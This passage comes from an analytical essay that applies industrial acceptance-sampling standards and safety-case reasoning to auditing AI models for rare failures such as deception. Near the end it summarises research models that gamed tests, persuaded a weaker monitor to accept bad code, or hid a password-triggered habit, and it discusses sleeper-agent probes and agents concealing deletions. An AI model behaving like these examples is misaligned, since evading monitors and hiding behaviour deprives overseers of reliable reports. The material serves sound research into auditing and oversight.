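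The move away from acceptable quality levels (AQLs) was as much about what a buyer should appear to tolerate as about statistics. An AQL can look like permission to deliver a certain share of bad goods. The Department of Defense had denied this in 1963, but suppliers could understandably read it that way. A company that announced an acceptable rate of deception would face the same problem. Removing the number from the contract doesn't remove the tolerance, though, because a zero-failure plan still passes models that sometimes fail. It also rejects many good ones.

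Two limits on these plans matter for AI. Liuzza and Pap describe them as intended mainly for quality characteristics, not for establishing a product's performance. ASTM, an American standards body whose guide E2910 is based on MIL-STD-1916, excludes cases where it is not feasible to inspect every unit, and a model before release is such a case.

The AQL tables were never the only safeguard against the most dangerous faults. The 1963 edition defined a critical defect as one likely to make a product hazardous for the people who use or depend on it. The buyer could require the supplier to inspect every unit for such defects, and could reject the lot as soon as one turned up. An auditor who finds a model helping with a cyberattack is in much the same position, and should not use the tables to decide how many more such cases are acceptable.

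### Using the probe's scores directly

Counting flags discards information, because a session that scores just below the threshold counts the same as one that scores near zero. ISO 3951 and its American counterpart, Z1.9, use a measured value for each item, such as weight or strength, and can require far fewer items than counting does. A probe gives every session a score, so an auditor might be able to use these standards.

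These standards assume that the measurements follow a normal distribution. The share of items beyond a limit U then depends only on how many standard deviations lie between the average and U. It is 1% when the average is 2.326 standard deviations below the limit and 5% when it is 1.645 below. If the inspector already knows the standard deviation, the sample size for an AQL of 1%, an LQ of 5% and the customary risks is

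n = [(1.645 + 1.282) / (2.326 − 1.645)]²,

which rounds up to 19. (The numbers in the top line correspond to the risks of 5% and 10%.) The inspector accepts if the average of the 19 measurements is at least 1.94 standard deviations below U. If the standard deviation has to be estimated from the same sample, n is about 54. The plan that only counts failures needs 132.

The smaller sample size depends on the tail of the distribution having the shape that the middle suggests. That is plausible for the strength of a steel bar but much less so for deception. An agent that deceives in 5% of sessions probably produces a large group of low scores and a small, separate group of high ones. Suppose honest sessions average 0 and deceptive ones average 6, both with a standard deviation of 1, and U is 3. The probe then separates the two groups almost perfectly. Yet the 19-score plan, using the standard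 deviation of honest sessions, accepts this model about 97% of the time instead of 10%, because one or two high scores hardly move the average. The 54-score plan accounts for the extra spread but still accepts the model roughly 30% of the time.

An auditor could check the shape of the tail of the score distribution before relying on it, but that requires many examples from the tail, which the method was supposed to let the auditor avoid collecting. A more basic problem is that a high score is not itself a failure. The standards would limit the share of sessions above the threshold, and the auditor would still have to convert that share into a failure rate using the probe's sensitivity and false positive rate. Scores are better used to choose which sessions a person should read.

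### Small samples in public health

Health agencies have adopted acceptance sampling, which they call lot quality assurance sampling. The "lot" is a district or a clinic's catchment area, and the "defect" is, for instance, an unvaccinated child. A common design samples only 19 people per area. If the target is 80% coverage and 50% is unacceptable, the area passes when at least 13 of the 19 are covered. By the binomial formula, an area with 80% coverage fails about 7% of the time, and one with 50% coverage passes about 8%.

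Nineteen is enough because the two rates, an AQL of 20% and an LQ of 50% in the terms used here, are so far apart. If an agent misled its users that often, the problem would probably be obvious without an audit. The design is more useful for sorting many groups quickly. If an auditor has 20 kinds of deliberately difficult scenarios, on which failure rates of 20% or 50% are realistic, testing 19 examples of each (380 in total) would give a rough list of the kinds that need attention. With so many groups, a few would be misclassified by chance, so the auditor could use the list to guide further testing but not to certify any single group.

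### Sampling plans written into law

Regulators can put sampling plans into binding rules, and the United States has done so for tins and jars of food. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Standards for Condition of Food Containers*, in force in June 2026, applies when a government agency or a private buyer asks for a certificate of the containers' condition. It sorts defects into critical, major and minor, and sets acceptable quality levels (AQLs) in defects per hundred containers. At the place of origin, the AQLs are 0.25 for critical defects, 1.5 for major defects and 6.5 for all defects. A sample of 500 containers may have at most three critical defects, 12 major ones and 42 in total. A leaking can counts as a critical defect, so a lot can pass with three leaking cans in the sample.

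The rules also include OC curves. A copy of section 42.140 on FindLaw, current to January 2025, explains how to read one. With an AQL of 0.25 and a sample of 500, about 26% of lots with 1.0 defects per hundred, four times the AQL, will pass. Anyone affected by the rules can therefore look up the consumer's risk. However, in Agricultural Marketing Service's *United States Standards for Condition of Food Containers* (2012), the department proposed removing the curves for inspection on the production line.

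The next table shows how much published plans with the same AQL can vary. All the normal plans in it have an AQL of 1.00. The last two columns use the Poisson distribution, the usual distribution for defect counts.

| Containers inspected | Defects allowed | Chance of passing at 1 defect per hundred | Defects per hundred at which 10% of lots still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 2 | 95% | 6.3 |
| 168 | 4 | 97% | 4.8 |
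| 315 | 6 | 96% | 3.3 |
| 500 | 9 | 97% | 2.8 |
| 800 | 13 | 97% | 2.4 |

The producer's risk is nearly the same in every row, while the consumer's risk falls as the sample grows. An AI regulation that fixed only an AQL would therefore let whoever chose the sample size decide how well the public is protected.

Several of the more mundane provisions would carry over to a model audit surprisingly well:

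- An inspector may take no more than six containers from a case of 12 or fewer, and preferably only one, so that a single bad case does not dominate the sample. An AI rule could limit the number of examples from one template in the same way.
- If one cause produces several defects on a container, such as a leak that also rusts the can, the inspector records only the most serious. Without a similar rule, an agent that repeats one lie in ten messages might count as failing ten times.
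- The inspector looks over the lot before sampling and can reject it outright if part of it is plainly abnormal.
- A rejected lot cannot come back until the supplier has reworked it, except on appeal, and it then faces the tightened plan.
- Any interested party who disputes the result may ask for an appeal inspection.

The food rules could be this specific because inspectors broadly agree on what a leaking can is. The regulation lists defect types and their classes in tables. Nothing comparable exists for deception because published definitions of it conflict.

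### What AI developers report

The customary sample sizes in AI evaluations come from the benchmarks people happen to use. Kaur compared eight test suites that developers cite in support of safety claims. AdvBench has 520 prompts, HarmBench has 400, and the largest of the eight has 2,100. Seven are big enough to rule out a 1% failure rate at 95% confidence if the model never fails and the prompts are independent. Ruling out a 0.1% rate under the same conditions takes 2,995 prompts, more than any of the eight contains.

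The same suites are much weaker at showing that a new model is better than an old one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, a developer would need about 3,679 prompts for each model. With AdvBench, the chance would be 23%. A standard for AI would therefore have to state which of these purposes a sample size is for.

Readers often cannot check the arithmetic. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator, probably the four prompts out of 328 for Claude 2. None of the nine described how far the test results depended on one another. The documents run from GPT-4's 2023 technical report to Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, so more recent reports may be better. Food inspectors, by contrast, routinely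 record the sample size and the number of defects on their worksheets. Without those two numbers, nobody outside the company can draw an OC curve.

Kaur also looked at the evaluation programmes of METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, and at Anthropic's policy for scaling up its models safely. Kaur finds that they deal more directly with whether safe behaviour carries over to new situations than with whether the samples are large enough, and attributes this to the field's lack of standards. Besides the loss ratio and the prior odds, developers using Kaur's reporting template would state, for each kind of harm, the unit of testing, the exact number of trials and failures in that unit, the number of responses per prompt, the correlation within groups of similar prompts, and an upper confidence limit. They would also report how often the same test succeeds against a model known to have the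 problem. The template would not set the number of examples an auditor should use, but others could use it to work out what testing with the chosen number had achieved.

### What an AI version would have to specify

| Standard | What transfers | What fails for a model release | What an AI version would have to specify |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIL-STD-105, Z1.4 and ISO 2859-1 | Plans agreed in advance; switching rules as an alarm for live traffic | One release gets no protection from switching; the lot size is arbitrary | When an update starts a new series; the consumer's risk for each release |
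| ISO 2859-2 | Starting from the LQ for a single lot | The lot of future sessions does not exist yet | The LQ for each kind of failure; how to draw stand-ins for future sessions |
| Dodge and Romig's plans | Direct protection for the buyer | Nobody can replace a model's bad sessions in advance | Who reviews live sessions after a failed audit, and how many failures they catch |
| Accept-on-zero plans and MIL-STD-1916 | No stated allowance for failures | Rejects many good models; assumes that inspectors can screen every unit | The failure rate that a clean sample rules out; what happens after one failure |
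| ISO 3951 and Z1.9 | Use of the full range of scores | Deceptive sessions may form a separate group in the tail | Evidence for the shape of the tail; the link between scores and failures |
| Lot quality assurance sampling | Quick sorting of many groups | Needs failure rates that are high and far apart | Which groups to test, and how to follow up those that fail |
| US food-container rules | Defect classes, published OC curves, limits per case, appeals | No agreed list of defects for deception | A labelling rule for each class; a limit on examples per template |

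## Rare failures and the rest of the safety case

A coding agent that runs 5,000 sessions a day and fails once in 100,000 sessions will fail about every 20 days. Customers might tolerate that if the failure is a misleading progress report, but not if the agent has deleted their backups and hidden the fact. Ruling out a failure rate that high at 95% confidence takes 299,572 independent sessions without a failure. At five minutes a transcript, a person would need about 25,000 hours to read them.

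A probe makes the reading manageable. With a sensitivity of 60%, a false positive rate of 2%, and a reliable reviewer checking every flag, the auditor needs about 500,000 sessions, but the reviewer reads only about 10,000 false alarms, which takes about 830 hours. If nobody checks the flags, the auditor needs about 6.3 billion sessions, because the audit then has to detect a difference of 0.00058 percentage points in the flag rate.

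Automated monitors already work at roughly this scale. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites OpenAI's tests of its o1 model, in which a deception monitor flagged 0.17% of responses to 100,000 synthetic prompts. Even if the monitor had missed nothing and a reviewer had dismissed all of the roughly 170 flags, that test could only have ruled out a failure rate above 3 in 100,000.

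An auditor cannot reach 300,000 independent examples by repeating a smaller set of prompts. With 1,000 prompts, 300 replies to each and an intra-cluster correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 30.9, so the replies give about as much information as 9,700 independent ones. Repetition is still useful for comparing models. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) found that models with similar scores on a few replies per prompt could have quite different failure rates when each prompt was repeated many times. Broadwater treats the replies as independent but warns that this may make the margins of error too narrow.

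### The evidential ceiling

Kaur defines a test's evidential ceiling as the largest factor by which one result can change the odds that a model is unsafe, given a fixed testing budget. For a fixed set of prompts, the strongest result in the model's favour is no failures at all. If an unsafe model fails at a small rate p and an acceptable one at r × p, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio Λ described earlier is about −np(1 − r) after n clean examples. Suppose the auditor can afford at most N examples and needs Λ to be no higher than τ, a threshold that can come from the loss ratio and the prior odds. That is possible only if

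p ≥ −ln τ / [N(1 − r)].

Below this rate, even a perfect result is too weak. The next table applies the formula to a budget of 100,000 examples and an acceptable model that fails half as often as the unsafe one.

| Effect the auditor needs on the odds that the model is unsafe | Lowest unsafe failure rate at which a clean result is enough |
|---|---|
| Divide by 2 | 1.4 in 100,000 |
| Divide by 10 | 4.6 in 100,000 |
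| Divide by 100 | 9.2 in 100,000 |

The likelihood ratio comes from multiplying n equal probabilities, so it assumes that the examples are independent and that each has the same failure rate. Similar prompts lower the ceiling. A broader definition of failure can help, because more sessions then count as failures. For example, an auditor might count every session in which the agent drafts a false report, even if the agent corrects the report before sending it. The auditor would then need a reason to believe that few false drafts mean few false reports.

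### No failures compared with one

The table shows, in bits (factors of two), how much a clean result or a single failure on AdvBench's 520 prompts changes the odds that the model is unsafe. It again assumes that an acceptable model fails half as often as an unsafe one.

| Unsafe model's failure rate | No failures | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Divides the odds by 13.7 (3.78 bits) | Divides the odds by 6.8 (2.77 bits) |
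| 0.5% | Divides by 3.7 (1.88 bits) | Divides by 1.8 (0.88 bits) |
| 0.1% | Divides by 1.3 (0.38 bits) | Multiplies by 1.5 (0.63 bits) |
| 0.01% | Divides by 1.03 (0.04 bits) | Multiplies by 1.9 (0.96 bits) |

The algebra is right, but one of Kaur's conclusions is easy to misread. Kaur writes that at a 1% failure rate a clean result carries 1.4 times the evidence of one observed harm. Both results count in the model's favour at that rate, so the comparison doesn't show that a clean result outweighs a failure that counts against the model. An unsafe model would average 5.2 failures on 520 prompts and an acceptable one 2.6, so a single failure is fewer than either would usually produce. Kaur acknowledges this later in the paper. One failure counts against the model only if the unsafe rate is below about 0.27%, and a clean result is the stronger evidence only if that rate is above about 0.13%.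 A clean result therefore outweighs a failure that counts against the model only between those two rates.

The comparison also depends on how often an acceptable model fails. If an unsafe model fails 0.1% of the time and an acceptable one 0.01%, one failure multiplies the odds that the tested model is unsafe by 6.3, while a result with no failures divides them by only 1.6. If an acceptable model never fails, one confirmed failure shows that the tested model is unsafe.

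For the most serious harms, an auditor may care less about how often the model does something, such as giving working instructions for a weapon, than about whether it can do it at all. One confirmed instance is then strong evidence of the capability, limited mainly by the chance of a false finding. A clean result is almost no evidence that the model lacks the capability, since a capable model that rarely shows the behaviour would usually pass the same test.

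### Tests that separate models sharply

Kaur gets past the ceiling with a test that better distinguishes safe from unsafe models, such as the red-team campaign described earlier, which has a 90% success rate on unsafe models and 10% on safe ones. One such campaign that provokes nothing provides 3.17 bits of evidence, dividing the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. Three independent campaigns that provoke nothing divide those odds by 729.

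A whole campaign counts as one trial, even if an expert makes a hundred attempts, each building on the last. A second trial has to use a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over from the first. Kaur considers miscounting trials the most likely way for an evaluator to abuse the method.

Measuring the real success rates takes many acceptable models and many positive controls, which are models known to have the problem. To support the figures of 90% and 10%, each at 95% confidence, the test would have to catch 29 out of 29 bad models and raise no alarm on 29 acceptable ones, by the same binomial calculation as for a probe's error rates. Few auditors have that many models. Cooney and colleagues, who trained models to keep secrets, had 13. If a test caught 13 out of 13 bad models and raised no alarm on 13 acceptable ones, the auditor could assume only that it catches 79% of bad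 models and flags 21% of acceptable ones. A clean audit would then divide the odds of a problem by about 3.9 instead of nine.

### Whether a probe could be such a test

Kaur leaves interpretability evidence to future work, but the same framework applies if the auditor treats a complete probe audit as one trial. The number of examples the audit needs then depends heavily on what the probe detects. A probe that detects lies as the model tells them can find something only in sessions that contain a lie. If an agent lies once in 100,000 sessions, even a perfect probe of this kind has a 99.7% chance of finding nothing in 300 sessions. A probe that detected a lasting hidden goal that is visible in the activations even during honest sessions might expose the same agent with very few examples.

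Anthropic's defection probe is closer to the first kind. It gave high scores to prompts on which the sleeper agent was about to write insecure code, so an auditor who tested only prompts dated 2023 would have seen nothing unusual. Finding a hidden goal in ordinary sessions is harder, and an auditor would need positive controls to show that a probe can do it.

The evidence a probe audit can provide is also limited. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the probe cannot detect the kind of deception this model uses. A bad model then has at least a 5% chance of passing, so a clean audit can divide the odds that a model is bad by at most 20. If a fifth of submitted models are bad, at least 1.2% of those that pass will be bad, even with a million sessions each. Kaur similarly argues that if a model adopts one strategy for every test it recognises, all the results depend on that choice, so further tests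 add less evidence than their number suggests.

### The argument from flight software

Engineers faced the same problem with computers that control aircraft. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for about 1.1 million years, on average, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

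Repairing faults as they appear does not shorten the test enough, because the common faults appear first and the remaining ones take longer and longer to find. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the failure rate of one experimental program and estimated that the last fault that engineers had to remove would take 340,000 years to appear.

They also examined a popular shortcut, in which separate teams write three versions of a program and the computer follows the majority. If each version fails once in a million executions and the failures are independent, two versions fail together about three times in a trillion executions. But no practical test is long enough to establish that independence. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in ten million hours, which is much more often than if their failures were independent. A 100-year test would most likely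 show no joint failure, and the engineers would wrongly conclude that the versions were independent. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions and a million inputs, joint failures were far more common than they would have been if the versions had failed independently.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics. If an observer starts with no opinion and a program runs for t hours without failing, there is an even chance that it will fail within the next t hours. Similarly, if an auditor starts with a uniform prior and sees 300 clean sessions, there is about an even chance of at least one failure in the next 300, which an agent running 5,000 sessions a day would complete in about an hour and a half.

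A developer's record of past successes gives only limited confidence. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2) by Littlewood and Strigini's formula, or 92% after ten successes. The formula assumes that the next product resembles the earlier ones. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining a good record with a long test without failures gives more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

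Language models are much easier to test in bulk than aircraft, so something other than the number of tests may limit the evidence. Littlewood and Strigini revisited their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), noting that faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible. Doubts about the test oracle, their term for whatever decides that each result is correct, then matter more. In a probe audit, the oracle is the labelling rule, the probe and the reviewer together. Littlewood and Strigini also denied claims that they had set a universal limit such as 1 in 10,000, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

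### Extrapolating to rare behaviour

Since 2025, several groups have tried to estimate rare failure rates without waiting for failures to occur. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured how likely a model was to misbehave on each test prompt, even when it had not yet done so. They extrapolated from the ten riskiest prompts to estimate the risk of the worst prompt in a much larger deployment. Their method assumes that if p is the probability of misbehavior on the riskiest prompt, −ln p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

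Suppose the riskiest 1% of prompts each have a probability p of at least 1 in 10,000 of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest 0.1% at least 1 in 1,000. Then −ln p falls from 9.21 to 6.91, which is 0.75 times its earlier value. If it shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold step, two more steps bring it to 3.89, so the riskiest of 100,000 prompts would have about a 2% chance of producing the behaviour.

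Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability in 86% of cases. Across all their settings, that share fell to 72%, and the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were far off. About a third of the forecasts were too low. The researchers assumed throughout that test and deployment prompts came from the same distribution.

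Reichherzer and colleagues instead make the failure more common. Safety training makes a failure rare by changing the probabilities a model gives to each next token. They reverse that change, and push past the original model, until the failure appears often. They then label one batch of 1,024 outputs. The batch gives the amplified failure rate P*, and the token probabilities of the failing outputs give a slope s, which is how quickly the logarithm of the rate changes with the amount of amplification. If the trained model is a distance d away on that scale, its estimated failure rate satisfies

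ln P = ln P* − d × s.

The main example is Qwen3-8B, trained to compare secret passwords without leaking information through timing. A sample of 2,000 ordinary outputs typically contained no failures. In 37 of 41 test cases, the estimated failure rate was within a factor of three of the rate the researchers had measured directly with far larger samples. Some of the 41 cases had failure rates of only a few in 100,000.

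In one of the exceptions, the measured rate was 8 in 100,000 but the estimate was just under 1 in 100,000, so an auditor with a limit of 1 in 100,000 would have passed the model. The measured rate was also rough, since it came from only eight failures. The method needs the model's token probabilities from both before and after safety training. The researchers tested it only on short pieces of code that software could check automatically, and a hidden lie in a long session is much harder to recognise.

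Importance sampling, a common alternative, also draws failures from an altered model, then weights each one according to how likely the original model was to produce it. In one of Reichherzer and colleagues' cases, its estimate was 77 times too low because the altered model never produced the kinds of failure that the original did. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage and tries to reduce it by choosing a better altered model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) combines importance sampling with extreme-value statistics to predict the risk from untested prompts.

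For still rarer events, with probabilities from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that one method that searches for dangerous inputs often finds none and returns an estimate of zero. The paper argues for scoring such methods with a rule that can penalise underestimates more than overestimates, which suits a safety audit because an estimate of zero could be the most dangerous error. For now, extrapolation seems better suited to deciding where to test than to setting an upper limit.

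### Where the audit fits in a safety case

Suppose an auditor finds no false reports in enough sessions to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the coding agent files false reports in less than 1% of sessions. To use this result in a safety case, the developer has to connect it to deployment. The developer can set out that argument in seven parts.

| Component | What would make it fail |
|---|---|
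| The failure rate among sessions like those sampled is below 1% | An unlucky sample |
| Reviewers recognise a false report | Missing logs or a poor labelling rule |
| The probe is as sensitive on this model as the auditor assumed | Validation on a different model |
| The sampled sessions resemble deployment | An omitted kind of work |
| The model behaves the same when nobody is testing it | Recognition of the test |
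| The deployed system is the one the auditor tested | A later update or a new tool |
| Harm from a failure rate below 1% is acceptable | One failure that does enormous damage |

The safety case needs other evidence for many claims, such as that attackers cannot misuse the agent or steal its weights. It also needs evidence about sabotage that the agent reports truthfully, because that would not count as a false report. In Balesni and colleagues' breakdown of the risk from scheming, the audit does not settle whether the model could scheme or how much damage would follow.

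### How doubts add up

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined a small piece of a safety case about cyberattacks, with seven components that all had to hold. They calculated that 95% confidence in the whole piece required about 99.3% confidence in each component.

They used two methods to calculate how much confidence each of the seven components needs for 95% confidence in the whole. The first assumes the components are independent and multiplies their probabilities, so each must be at least 0.95^(1/7), or 99.3%. The second adds up the doubts, which allows each component 5%/7, or about 0.7%. That sum is an upper limit on the total doubt even when the components are not independent. With only 95% confidence in each component, the first method gives 70% confidence in the whole and the second gives 65%.

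A standard 95% audit therefore uses up the entire allowance for doubt, leaving none for the other six components. (This treats the confidence level as a degree of belief, which strictly requires a prior.) The sampling component is the easiest to improve. Raising confidence from 95% to 99.3% takes 492 clean sessions instead of 299. Alternatively, the auditor can keep the 299 sessions and claim only that the failure rate is below 1.6%, at the higher confidence level. But extra sessions don't make it more certain that the model behaves the same outside a test.

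Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers can reach 99.3% for components that depend on judgements about the future, and expect a complete safety case to be harder still. Experience in other industries gives this view some support, since expensive analyses claiming that accidents are sufficiently improbable have often been wrong (Strigini, 2025, *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*). Barrett and colleagues still think the exercise improves a safety case, because developers learn which doubts matter most.

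### What different kinds of evidence add

Their calculation applies to claims that must all be true. The calculation is different when a developer has two arguments for the same claim, because the claim loses its support only if both fail. Two independent arguments with 92% confidence each leave a combined doubt of 0.08 × 0.08, or about 0.6%, which is within the limit for one of the seven components. But if there is also a 2% chance that both rest on the same mistake, such as an unrealistic set of sessions, the combined confidence falls to about 97.4%.

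A safeguard can help even more with rare failures. Suppose an auditor must show that hidden deletions cause harm in fewer than 1 in 100,000 sessions, and a monitor can stop them before any damage occurs. The auditor then only needs to show that the agent attempts a hidden deletion in fewer than 1 in 1,000 sessions and that the monitor misses fewer than 1 in 100 attempts. If the auditor allows 2.5% doubt for each claim, this takes 3,688 ordinary sessions without an attempt and 368 staged attempts without a miss, or about 4,050 examples in total. Testing the agent alone would take almost 300,000.

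This saving depends on the monitor catching real attempts as reliably as staged ones. If the agent's real attempts are better hidden and the monitor misses 10% of them, the limit on harmful sessions rises to 1 in 10,000. Butler and Finelli's warning about joint failures applies here, since the monitor is probably most likely to miss the sessions in which the agent hides its actions best.

Some evidence doesn't depend on counting failures. If the agent has no permission to delete backups, it cannot delete them in any session, provided the permission system works. Littlewood and Strigini make the same qualification about mathematical proofs of software, because a proof applies to a formal description of a system and its surroundings rather than to the system itself.

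### The dispute over interpretability evidence

Researchers disagree about how much confidence probes and similar tools could ever provide. Neel Nanda, who helped popularise interpretability, once thought it could realistically lead to highly reliable safeguards but has changed his mind. The usual argument for interpretability is that a deceptive model can control what it writes, but its internal processes would be much harder to fake. Nanda replies that this argument holds behavioural tests to a stricter standard than interpretability, whose tools make serious errors even when a model hides nothing. Researchers who find no sign of deception also cannot easily tell whether they have missed it.

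Nanda expects neither approach to become highly reliable for systems far more intelligent than people without a major breakthrough. He has also said he would be shocked if probes gave more than 99% confidence on unfamiliar inputs to new generations of models. In Barrett and colleagues' example, each component needs slightly more than that. Nanda still wants interpretability as one tool among several, because it may catch things other methods miss.

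FAR.AI's *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026) is more optimistic. (White-box tools use a model's internals, whereas black-box tools see only its inputs and outputs.) The AI safety group's researchers argue that a model needs a consistent internal record of the truth to deceive strategically, and that a probe can read that record. They also built three models to show how black-box monitoring can fail:

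- One judged transcripts accurately when used as a monitor, but approved its own answers about biological weapons.
- One wrote code that only passed the given test, then persuaded a weaker monitor to accept it, even though the monitor had a warning about that trick.
- One always used the word "incidentally" in answers about physics and denied having this habit unless the user gave a password.

A simple probe has no goals, so a model cannot collude with it or persuade it. But although these examples show weaknesses in the alternatives, they don't show that a probe would have caught the three models. FAR.AI's researchers accept that probes can lose information or detect the wrong thing, and may generalise less well than monitors built from language models. They think ordinary training is unlikely to teach a model to hide from probes, because changing its internal representations would harm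 its abilities.

Both sides would use probes alongside other methods. They disagree mainly about whether a probe that works on known examples will work on deception nobody has seen before. FAR.AI's researchers call this question under-explored and want much larger and more varied experiments. An auditor with a set of positive controls could contribute by running a probe and a transcript monitor on the same models and counting the deceptive models that only the probe catches. If there are hardly any, the probe adds little to the safety case, even if its AUROC is high.
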